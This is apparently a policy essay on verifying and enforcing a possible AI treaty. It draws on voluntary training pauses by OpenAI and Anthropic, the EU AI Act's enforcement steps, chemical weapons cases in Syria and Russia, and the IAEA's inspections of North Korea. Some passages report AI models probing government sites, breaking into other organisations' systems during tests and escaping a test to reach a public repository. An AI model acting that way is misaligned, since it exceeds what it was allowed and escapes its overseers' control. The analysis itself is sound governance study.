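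Pauses are not necessarily rare, either. OpenAI's pause in September was its second in three months, and the company expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A developer may tolerate losing a few weeks of training once, but a rival who could trigger such a pause every few months with a plausible allegation could do the developer serious harm.

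### Restraining oneself and obeying a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic were protecting themselves from their own models. They knew where their computers were and could read every log without revealing secrets to anyone. A false alarm would have harmed mostly the companies themselves. State A, by contrast, would have to open its sites to foreigners and stop work because a rival suspected it, and the rival would gain from the delay whether or not the suspicion was correct.

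A company that pauses voluntarily also decides for itself when the danger has passed. It can stop more readily because it knows it can start again, but outsiders get little assurance. OpenAI could have lifted its pause too early, and no government or other company had the right to object. Under a treaty, somebody else would have to verify that the chips were off and agree on when they could be switched on again, and the two sides could dispute each of those decisions.

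Even voluntary restraint can arouse suspicion. 罗 points out that the companies calling for everyone to slow down are the ones in the lead, and argues that genuine warnings about risk must rest on rules that treat everyone alike. A government that was behind in AI would probably say the same about a request from Washington to pause. The two companies show that developers can act within hours or days on incomplete evidence and recover afterwards. But their decisions about their own models don't show whether a state would do the same at a rival's request, which is a political question.

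## The European Union's enforcement steps for general-purpose AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own precautions, but a regulator in the European Union can demand more. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as those that could follow from losing control of a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

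Most of the Act's duties require a company to manage a danger, whereas a red line forbids something outright. But the Commission, like a treaty body, often has to respond before it knows whether anyone has broken the rules. The Act gives it several steps, each with its own legal trigger.

| Step | Article | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk |
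| Structured dialogue | 91–93 | None |
| Information request | 91 | "Necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Information is "insufficient", or to "investigate systemic risks" |
| Measures to reduce a risk | 93 | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | A finding that the company intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to cooperate |

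### Questions and evaluations

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. In the Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. An alert does not restrict anyone, but it lets the Commission use its other powers to investigate. Suspicions can also reach the AI Office through channels it has opened for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

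The AI Office may invite a company to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access or changes, and it needs no evidence to do so. Because the dialogue is at the AI Office's discretion, a company cannot delay a formal request by insisting on talks first.

The Commission does not need to suspect a breach before it sends a formal information request under Article 91. It may ask for the documents that the Act requires a company to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can therefore question every provider routinely, whereas American police need reasonable suspicion to stop somebody. Routine requests carry little stigma because a company that receives the same letter as its competitors does not look like a suspect.

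Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the answers to its questions are "insufficient" to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. Neither ground sets a probability threshold. The first depends on what the AI Office doesn't know, which suits a step meant to gather information.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, the evaluators' access may include the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

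### Concern about a danger

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". "Serious" presumably refers to the size of the possible harm and "substantiated" to the evidence for it, but the article defines neither word. If evaluators saw a 10 percent chance that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the concern would clearly be serious, but the company could argue that it was unsubstantiated. I-CONnect's *Delegated powers political choices* warns that the lack of objective criteria for managing systemic risk makes arbitrary decisions more likely.

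The Commission's concern is that a model may be dangerous, so a company may have to add safeguards even if it has followed every rule. A treaty body, by contrast, has to estimate the probability that a state broke the rules. Because asking for safeguards does not accuse the company of a breach, the Commission can act early without making a false accusation, though it may still burden a company whose model turns out to be harmless.

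The concern also has to come from an evaluation, so a whistleblower's report is not enough by itself, however convincing. Article 93 separately lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly deal with documentation, copyright and legal representatives in the EU. That power does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission therefore apparently has to evaluate a model before it can require a company to adopt a particular safeguard.

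Requiring an evaluation before a coercive step is good policy if evaluations are quick and reliable. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late November, the AI Office was still asking experts how outside evaluators might work inside AI companies for extended periods, and it planned a workshop on the subject for January 2027 (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

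### Taking a model off the market

The Commission may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The only condition is the one that applies to every measure in Article 93, that it be "necessary and appropriate". On the wording alone, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for a better safety filter, but not before it can ask for the whole model to be removed. The draft superintelligence treaty has a similar oddity, since it requires a breach finding for extra monitoring but not for a military strike.

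The EU's version is less dangerous because a company can go to court, where judges might well require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a filter. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". This is a statement of policy, which a future Commission could change.

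A withdrawal can cost a company more than a fine. The maximum fine is normally 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of sales. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose about as much revenue by withdrawing all its products from the EU for 55 days. The Commission can fine a company only after finding that it acted intentionally or negligently, but a withdrawal does not require fault.

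Enforcement steps that assign more blame to the company therefore require more evidence, but a more burdensome step does not always require more. This is reasonable because a regulator can wait for proof before imposing a fine, but may need to act sooner if a model is dangerous.

The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage. These orders require only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, based on a first look at the evidence. For example, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention such orders, so a company that received one might argue that the Commission had no right to create this power in procedural rules.

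### Fines for refusing to cooperate

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act's rules on AI models or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. It can also fine a company for withholding information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or denying evaluators access.

These are separate offences. If a company denies the evaluators access, the Commission has to prove only that the company did so intentionally or negligently, not that its model is dangerous. The penalty for misleading answers also makes simple questions more useful, because a company now takes a risk if it lies.

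Suppose a company knows that its model breaks the rules, that an evaluation has an 80 percent chance of revealing this, and that every offence brings the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover. Allowing the evaluation costs the company 2.4 percent on average, while refusing costs 3 percent for certain, so it does better to allow it. But if discovery would also force the company to withdraw the model, at a cost of another 7 percent, allowing the evaluation costs 8 percent on average, and the company does better to refuse and pay the fine.

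A company that refuses access may prevent the evaluation on which mitigation measures depend, unless the AI Office can learn enough from the public version of the model. Because the condition for a withdrawal is loose, the Commission could still demand that the company withdraw the model. Refusing would then cost 10 percent, and the company would again do better to cooperate.

The Commission might also be tempted to fine a company as heavily for refusing access as it would for the danger it suspects but cannot prove. Article 101 requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so the company could argue in court that refusing access deserves less than the maximum fine. If the court agreed, the fine would be fairer, but more companies would choose to pay it rather than grant access.

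### Hearings, settlements and reopened cases

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps take time, but the Commission can order interim measures to protect the public before any of them begin.

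A case can also end in a settlement. If a company offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission doesn't have to decide whether the company broke the law. This works well if the main aim is to make a model safer soon, but the regulator may stop investigating before it knows what happened, and other companies then learn less about what the law requires.

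The procedural rules limit that danger by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks its commitments, if the earlier decision relied on misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. A closed case is therefore much closer to Picinali's conditional acquittal than to a full acquittal. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each information request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

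### The record to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay these powers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, as Mätzler reports. They covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

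The first serious case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

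On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Eighteen weeks after its powers began, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. By then OpenAI had twice paused some of its training as an urgent precaution, on its own initiative rather than the Commission's.

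Both companies have already admitted that the break-ins happened, so more facts may not settle the case, and much of the dispute is about the law. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers a model that escapes during testing. An evaluation of the model's capabilities cannot answer that question, which only a court can decide. Soares quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run "until its retirement". But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act regulates products, with concepts such as placing a model on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how it applies to unreleased models.

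A recall would not help much with such a model either, since the company has not yet released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut one model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes the problem.

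The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The Commission could not yet fine anyone at that time, and it is unclear whether it will penalise the omission now. It is not publicly known whether the scientific panel has sent any alerts, or what OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Commission. Nobody will know how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated" until the Commission takes further enforcement steps and somebody challenges them.

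### What depends on power over companies

AI companies have reason to comply with the Commission's early steps because they want to sell in the EU. If a company ignores questions from the Commission, the Commission can fine it a share of its turnover and close the EU market to it. A treaty body could declare a state in violation for refusing to admit inspectors, but it would have no similar way to collect a fine. It would have to persuade other states to restrict trade with that state, at some cost to themselves.

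The Commission also makes its own enforcement decisions. It consults or informs a board of national representatives at some stages, but companies have no vote on whether they are investigated. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, by contrast, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. A company that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can appeal to a court whose judgments both sides must obey, but powerful states rarely accept a court with that much authority over their security.

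Deep access also depends on trust. A company may fear leaks, but the Commission does not build competing models, and its evaluators are legally required to protect business secrets. A state that feared spying by a rival's inspectors would be unlikely to agree to switch off logging while they worked.

Treaty negotiators could still borrow some of the Act's design. A treaty could provide for routine questions to every party, make misleading answers a separate violation, and allow urgent safety measures without a finding of breach. It could also let a suspected state settle a case by accepting binding safeguards, with a right to reopen the case if the state failed to follow them.

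## Chemical weapons: clarification requests, unused inspections and Syria's suspension

The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines routine checks, formal questions and inspections that no single country can veto. It took effect in 1997, and its 193 member states may not make, keep or use chemical weapons. Its treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), answers to an Executive Council of 41 states and a Conference of all the members. The OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections by 2019, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019). Most were routine visits to declared sites, which don't involve an accusation against the country inspected.

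Suspected breaches have a separate procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* covers questions and inspections, and Article XII covers penalties.

| Step | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification request, with 10 days to answer | Any member | A "doubt or concern" |
| Challenge inspection, with 12 hours' notice | Any member, unless the Council blocks it | A concern about "possible non-compliance" |
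| Suspension of rights | Conference | The state has missed a deadline for putting things right |
| Collective measures | Conference, which can only recommend them | Possible "serious damage" to the treaty's purpose |
| Referral to the United Nations | Conference or Council | "Particular gravity" |

A state that finds an answer inadequate can ask the Council to seek a better one, and the Council can have experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can ask for a special session of the Conference.

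The draft superintelligence treaty copied much of this procedure, with shorter deadlines, but not the rule for challenge inspections. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

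No step requires a set level of confidence that a breach occurred. The penalties depend on how grave the breach is and whether the state has defied a request, so members have to decide for themselves how sure they need to be.

### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect, although members have had plenty of suspicions. The risk of losing a vote in the Council cannot be the main reason they made no requests. In September 2013 the Council created an even stronger inspection right that applied only to Syria. Inspectors were to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The Council could not stop such a visit, but Trapp reports that nobody used this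 right either.

Trapp, who helped to negotiate the convention and then worked for the OPCW, thinks states saw too much political risk in a formal investigation. They also had reason to fear that a failed one would discredit the procedure. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that another state has a hidden stockpile, and inspectors have an even chance of finding it if it exists. There is then a 40 percent chance that they find it and a 60 percent chance that they find nothing. If they find nothing, the suspect will say that they have cleared it, although it is still 67 percent likely to have a stockpile.

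The Council must then consider whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay for the inspection. The accuser therefore bears most of the embarrassment of a failed inspection, while all members benefit from a successful one, so each has a reason to wait for another to request one.

Two other explanations are plausible but hard to document, because governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection. An accuser has to provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which could expose its intelligence sources. It may also fear that if it requests an inspection of a rival's military laboratory, the rival will retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's laboratories.

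The long disuse of challenge inspections probably makes the problem worse, because the first one ever would look like an accusation before it began. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring several short-notice inspections every year at sites drawn by lot. Inspectors would get some practice, and a visit to State A's warehouses would look less unusual.

States have also had alternatives. When new reports of chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate them and a second team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria agreed to both. Trapp argues that this flexibility created a weakness, because members had never agreed on the teams' procedures or standard of proof. Syria and its ally Russia could influence how the teams worked and then attack their conclusions.

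On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, without first requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one, and questions their choice of one of the targets. An inspection would have been a poor way to stop the next attack, but it might have tested the evidence about that site.

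### Asking Russia about Alexei Navalny

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a nerve agent of the Novichok type, developed by Soviet scientists, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the result that October. Russia denied any involvement. On 5 October 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions under Article IX. Russia replied within the ten-day limit, but it repeated its denials and asked Western governments questions in return. The 45 states said Russia had not answered their questions.

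They had taken more than thirteen months to send the questions, so a shorter deadline for the reply would have made little difference. The reply was also weak evidence, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both have denied the poisoning. Article IX requires an answer "sufficient" to resolve the doubt but provides no neutral judge to decide whether it is. The strongest remaining step was a challenge inspection, but that required naming a place, and a year after the poisoning it was far from clear which building in Russia inspectors should visit.

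The request did put the accusation on record and oblige Russia to respond. Britain responded less formally to a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. It demanded an explanation from Russia, but Trapp notes that it did not follow Article IX in doing so. It also hinted that Russia had hidden part of its chemical weapons programme, but never pursued this formally at the OPCW.

Questions seem to work better when the state that receives them wants to settle the matter. Revill, Borrie and colleagues conclude in *Compliance and Enforcement* (2019) that consultations can establish common facts and resolve minor technical problems "when political support is forthcoming". In *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021), Trapp and Tang recommend using them more. The OPCW publishes almost nothing about its consultations, so outsiders cannot tell how often they succeed.

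### From fact-finding to attribution in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of military strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. International teams eliminated its declared stockpile within about a year. But according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, Syria carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, mostly with chlorine.

The Fact-Finding Mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them, so in 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and later for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate in November 2017.

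OPCW members then created their own Investigation and Identification Team. Its first report covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, which affected at least 106 people. The table traces that case.

| Event | Date | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission's reports | November 2017 and June 2018 | 7 and 15 months |
| Members vote 82–24 to create the new team | 27 June 2018 | 15 months |
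| The team blames Syria | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
| Council gives Syria 90 days to put things right | 9 July 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| Director-General reports that Syria has not done so | 14 October 2020 | 3 years 6 months |
| Conference votes 87–15 to suspend Syria's rights, with 34 abstentions | 21 April 2021 | 4 years |

Other inquiries took even longer. The Fact-Finding Mission reported in January 2022 on an alleged attack in October 2016, according to records cited by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The new team attributed the Douma attack to Syria in January 2023, almost five years after the American-led strikes in response to it.

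The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had carried out the Ltamenah attacks. The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase for the evidence needed for an arrest warrant, but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The team's standard is therefore closer to the one for an arrest in American law than to the one for a conviction.

The evidence may have been much stronger than the standard of proof required, since a standard sets only a minimum. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the text of the suspension decision, gives the type of aircraft in each attack, the airbase it left from and the approximate time. Chemical analysis of the sarin also matched details that Syria had declared. The team reached its conclusions even though Syria refused to cooperate or give it access.

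### Why members took away only Syria's vote

Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW, but it remained a member with all its obligations. JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) reported that people largely regarded the vote to suspend these rights as symbolic. It was still the first time members had used Article XII.

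The decision expresses no doubt about Syria's guilt, and it says the attacks establish "by direct implication" that Syria had kept some of its chemical weapons. It therefore gives little support to defending the sanction as a mild response to middling evidence.

Members may instead have been punishing Syria for missing the 90-day deadline, which they could prove. But past practice suggests that they would not have punished a state for a missed deadline if they did not suspect it of anything worse. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, and the OPCW responded with advice and technical help. When Russia and the United States were about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their own stockpiles, members asked them for plans, regular reports and visits. Trapp says that members considered using Article XII and immediately rejected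 it as unwise.

Moreover, Syria could not have met the deadline if it was innocent. The Council had told it to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and a government that had not carried out the attacks would have had nothing to declare. In effect, the Council had already decided that Syria was guilty, and the suspension punished it for using some of its chemical weapons and hiding the rest.

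Voting rules limit the response mainly at the Security Council. Article XII lets the Conference recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but not order them, and only the Security Council can authorise force. Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* describes further Security Council sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

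It is less clear whether the Conference would have gone further. It needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, so the suspension required 68 of the 102 votes and received 87. If all 34 abstainers had voted against a stronger proposal, it would have required 91 votes, and the same 87 supporters would not have been enough. Sponsors who wanted a clear majority therefore had a reason to propose something mild.

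Better evidence may have slightly increased support for acting against Syria. The 2018 decision to create the team won 77 percent of the votes cast, and the 2021 decision to suspend Syria, made after the team had published two reports, won 85 percent. Ten states that had opposed the team either abstained on the suspension or supported it. The Trench warns that the figures do not show why states changed their votes. Many opponents still questioned the team's legitimacy, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

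Russia was not open to persuasion in the same way. It ended the joint investigation just after investigators had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The early steps in Syria slowly turned contested reports into detailed findings, as intended. But stronger evidence did not lead to a stronger response, because Russia did not want one and could block it. Instead of the choice that graded responses were meant to avoid, other governments faced a choice between a symbolic penalty and bombing Syria without the Security Council's approval.

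### The return of Syria's rights in 2026

The suspension did not make Bashar al-Assad's government cooperate. It also cannot have ended the 300 attacks that The Trench counts, because the last was in 2018, before the suspension. Syria's cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in, and from March 2025 OPCW teams visited declared and suspected sites, took samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme.

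Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found. Syria amended its declaration in June. This confirmed what inspectors had suspected for years but could not prove while Assad's government obstructed them.

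On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, more than five years after the suspension. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure first, but it had not done so. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* notes that 19 of the OPCW's 26 outstanding issues were still unresolved ten days earlier. The Conference had made an exception possible in November 2025 by letting the Council take "any progress made" into account. That decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), says that it sets no precedent.

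The exception was sensible. Requiring full compliance makes sense when a government is hiding weapons, but the new authorities were still finding out what Assad had left behind. An AI treaty could plan for similar cases by restoring rights in stages. A state might recover its vote once inspectors could go wherever they asked, and its right to hold office once the inspectors had resolved the remaining issues. A suspended government would then have a reason to open its sites, even if it could not yet account for everything in them.

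## North Korea, 1992 to 1994: access refused

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors found North Korea in breach nine months after their first doubts, whereas four years passed between the Ltamenah attacks and Syria's suspension. Much of the inspectors' evidence came from samples that North Korea had let them take.

In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. North Korean officials said technicians had extracted it in a single operation in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods taken from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

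### Plutonium and waste that did not match

A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel. To use it in a weapon, technicians must dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive waste. Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium, the waste, and the "glove boxes" in which technicians had handled the purified plutonium.

*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how the results contradicted the declaration. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The glove boxes held traces from 1989, 1990 and 1991, not only from 1990 as declared. The mix of plutonium types in the waste and the glove boxes also differed from the mix in the declared plutonium, so some of the plutonium must have come from other fuel. Hans Blix, who led the agency, compared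 the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

The samples could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. If North Korea had processed extra fuel from an old research reactor, it had at most a few tens of grams more than it had declared. If it had taken fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, perhaps during a shutdown of about 70 days in 1989, it might have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the traces in the glove boxes.

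### Two buried waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The waste was therefore the best place to look for evidence.

In autumn 1992 the IAEA received satellite pictures of two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. One was an outdoor site, laid out like a waste site in Iraq, that somebody had recently covered with earth and planted with trees. The other was a building near the separation plant. IAEA officials had visited it in September and seen a single storey containing some military equipment. Older pictures showed a lower storey, since buried, and trenches that might have carried pipes from the plant.

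The pictures showed that North Korea was very likely concealing something, but they could not show what was underground. North Korea might have been hiding waste from a bomb programme or from a smaller undeclared experiment.

### From questions to a breach finding

The table follows the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) as far as the breach finding.

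| Date | Step | North Korea's response |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 1992 | Questions, more samples and requests for records | Some information and two short site visits |
| 30 November to 1 December | Informal request to visit both suspected sites and take samples | No clear answer, then objections |
| 9 February 1993 | Formal request for a special inspection | An offer of more talks |
| 25 February | IAEA's Board calls access "essential and urgent" | Refusal on 10 March, notice of withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March |
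| 1 April | Breach finding and referral to the Security Council | Still no access |
| 11 May | Security Council asks North Korea to reconsider | Suspension of the withdrawal in June, but no access |

The agency could request a special inspection if the information it had was "not adequate" for its job, so it did not have to show that a breach was probable. The EU's rule for evaluating an AI model also depends on a lack of information. But the agency had never used the procedure at an undeclared site. Blix tried an informal visit first because it would be "less dramatic", and that attempt took ten weeks.

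North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on intelligence from the United States, which it considered an enemy. In March the Americans and South Koreans also resumed a large annual military exercise. In its withdrawal statement, North Korea predicted that if it opened one base, the United States would demand another. The IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, without success. Because an innocent state might have refused on the same grounds, the refusal was weaker evidence of a bomb programme than the buried storey.

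The IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach because it had denied access. The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. The agency could prove the refusal, and its samples were strong evidence that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but it could only suspect that kilograms of plutonium were missing.

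The Security Council responded mildly, with a resolution in May 1993 that imposed no sanctions. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a history of the case published by the United Nations.

American officials disagreed about how much North Korea was hiding. In November 1993 a joint intelligence estimate put the chance that it already had one or two bombs at "better than even", but the State Department's analysts dissented. Three people involved in the policy later dismissed the estimate as "precision without accuracy" (Froscher, *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, 2019). Even with the estimate, a military strike was unattractive because, as Pentagon officials pointed out, it could start a war and nobody knew where the plutonium was (Deseret News, *Dilemma deepens over N. Korea's nuclear status*, 1993).

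### The fuel rods of May 1994

The IAEA had another chance to find out in spring 1994, when North Korea shut down the reactor to replace its fuel. North Korea said that almost all of the roughly 7,700 rods had been in the reactor since 1986, in which case it could not have taken kilograms of plutonium from earlier fuel. If it had replaced the fuel in 1989, the rods would show about five years of use instead of eight. Inspectors wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions, because rods near the centre of a reactor are used much more intensively than those at the edge.

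On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had started unloading fuel without the safeguards the agency had requested. It had said the job would take two months, but it removed almost all the fuel in less than one, using a machine previously unknown to Western intelligence. On 30 May the UN Security Council warned that the chance to secure the rods would be "lost within days", and on 2 June the IAEA announced that the chance was gone. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead, but inspectors could no longer tell where in the reactor each rod had been.

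The rods also contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. The reactor had kept running during the inquiry, as the NPT allowed. If it produced plutonium at the rate Albright assumes for later years, it made roughly 9 kilograms between the first doubts and the shutdown. If North Korea had agreed to stop the reactor while inspectors investigated, it would have had much less plutonium to bargain with in 1994.

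### Sanctions threatened, then dropped

China had already delayed an American resolution threatening further action that spring and favoured a milder statement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At UN, China Stalls US Drive for Action Against North Korea*. After the IAEA lost track of the rods, the United States broke off talks with North Korea and proposed sanctions in two stages. The first stage centred on an arms embargo and left out economic sanctions in the hope of avoiding a Chinese veto, The Independent's *Washington urges N Korea embargo* reported. Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that an international conference should have equal standing with sanctions and that China's vote was very important, according to a call record from the Clinton Library (1994). Japan was also reluctant to support sanctions.

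The first stage was therefore mild more because stronger measures lacked votes than because the evidence was in doubt. On 10 June, the IAEA's Board imposed a small penalty of its own by suspending about $250,000 a year in technical aid. North Korea responded by leaving the agency, although the NPT still obliged it to accept inspections.

By then the United States was planning strikes on the Yongbyon reactor and considering sending more troops to South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions would make war more likely, went to see North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Carter telephoned Washington during a briefing for Clinton on military plans and said Kim was open to a freeze. Clinton said a freeze had to mean no new fuel in the reactor, no separation of plutonium from the old fuel, and inspectors on site.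 On 22 June he announced that North Korea had agreed, and he suspended the push for sanctions.

Kim faced the threat of sanctions and the offer of talks at the same time, so it is hard to tell which persuaded him. Critics thought Clinton had given up the pressure too soon. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* urged the government to use the lull to strengthen American forces and line up support for sanctions in case North Korea did not end its weapons programme.

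### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would shut its small reactor and its separation plant, stop building two much larger reactors, and leave the used fuel in storage, all under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime.

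The agreement postponed the dispute over the waste sites. The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994) required North Korea to satisfy the IAEA about its original declaration only when "a significant portion" of the new reactor project was complete, but before key nuclear parts arrived. The initial estimate was that inspections would resume in about five years. By 2000, according to Albright and Wolfsthal (2000), the estimate had slipped to 2004, but the agreement collapsed before then.

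The freeze did not reveal past activity or stop work at hidden sites, and a pause of declared computing clusters would have the same limits. In 1998 some American analysts suspected that North Korea was building a second plutonium complex underground at Kumchang-ri. The following May, North Korea admitted American inspectors in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and they found neither a reactor nor a separation plant. The visit prevented a false accusation, but paying for access gives a state a reason to look suspicious.

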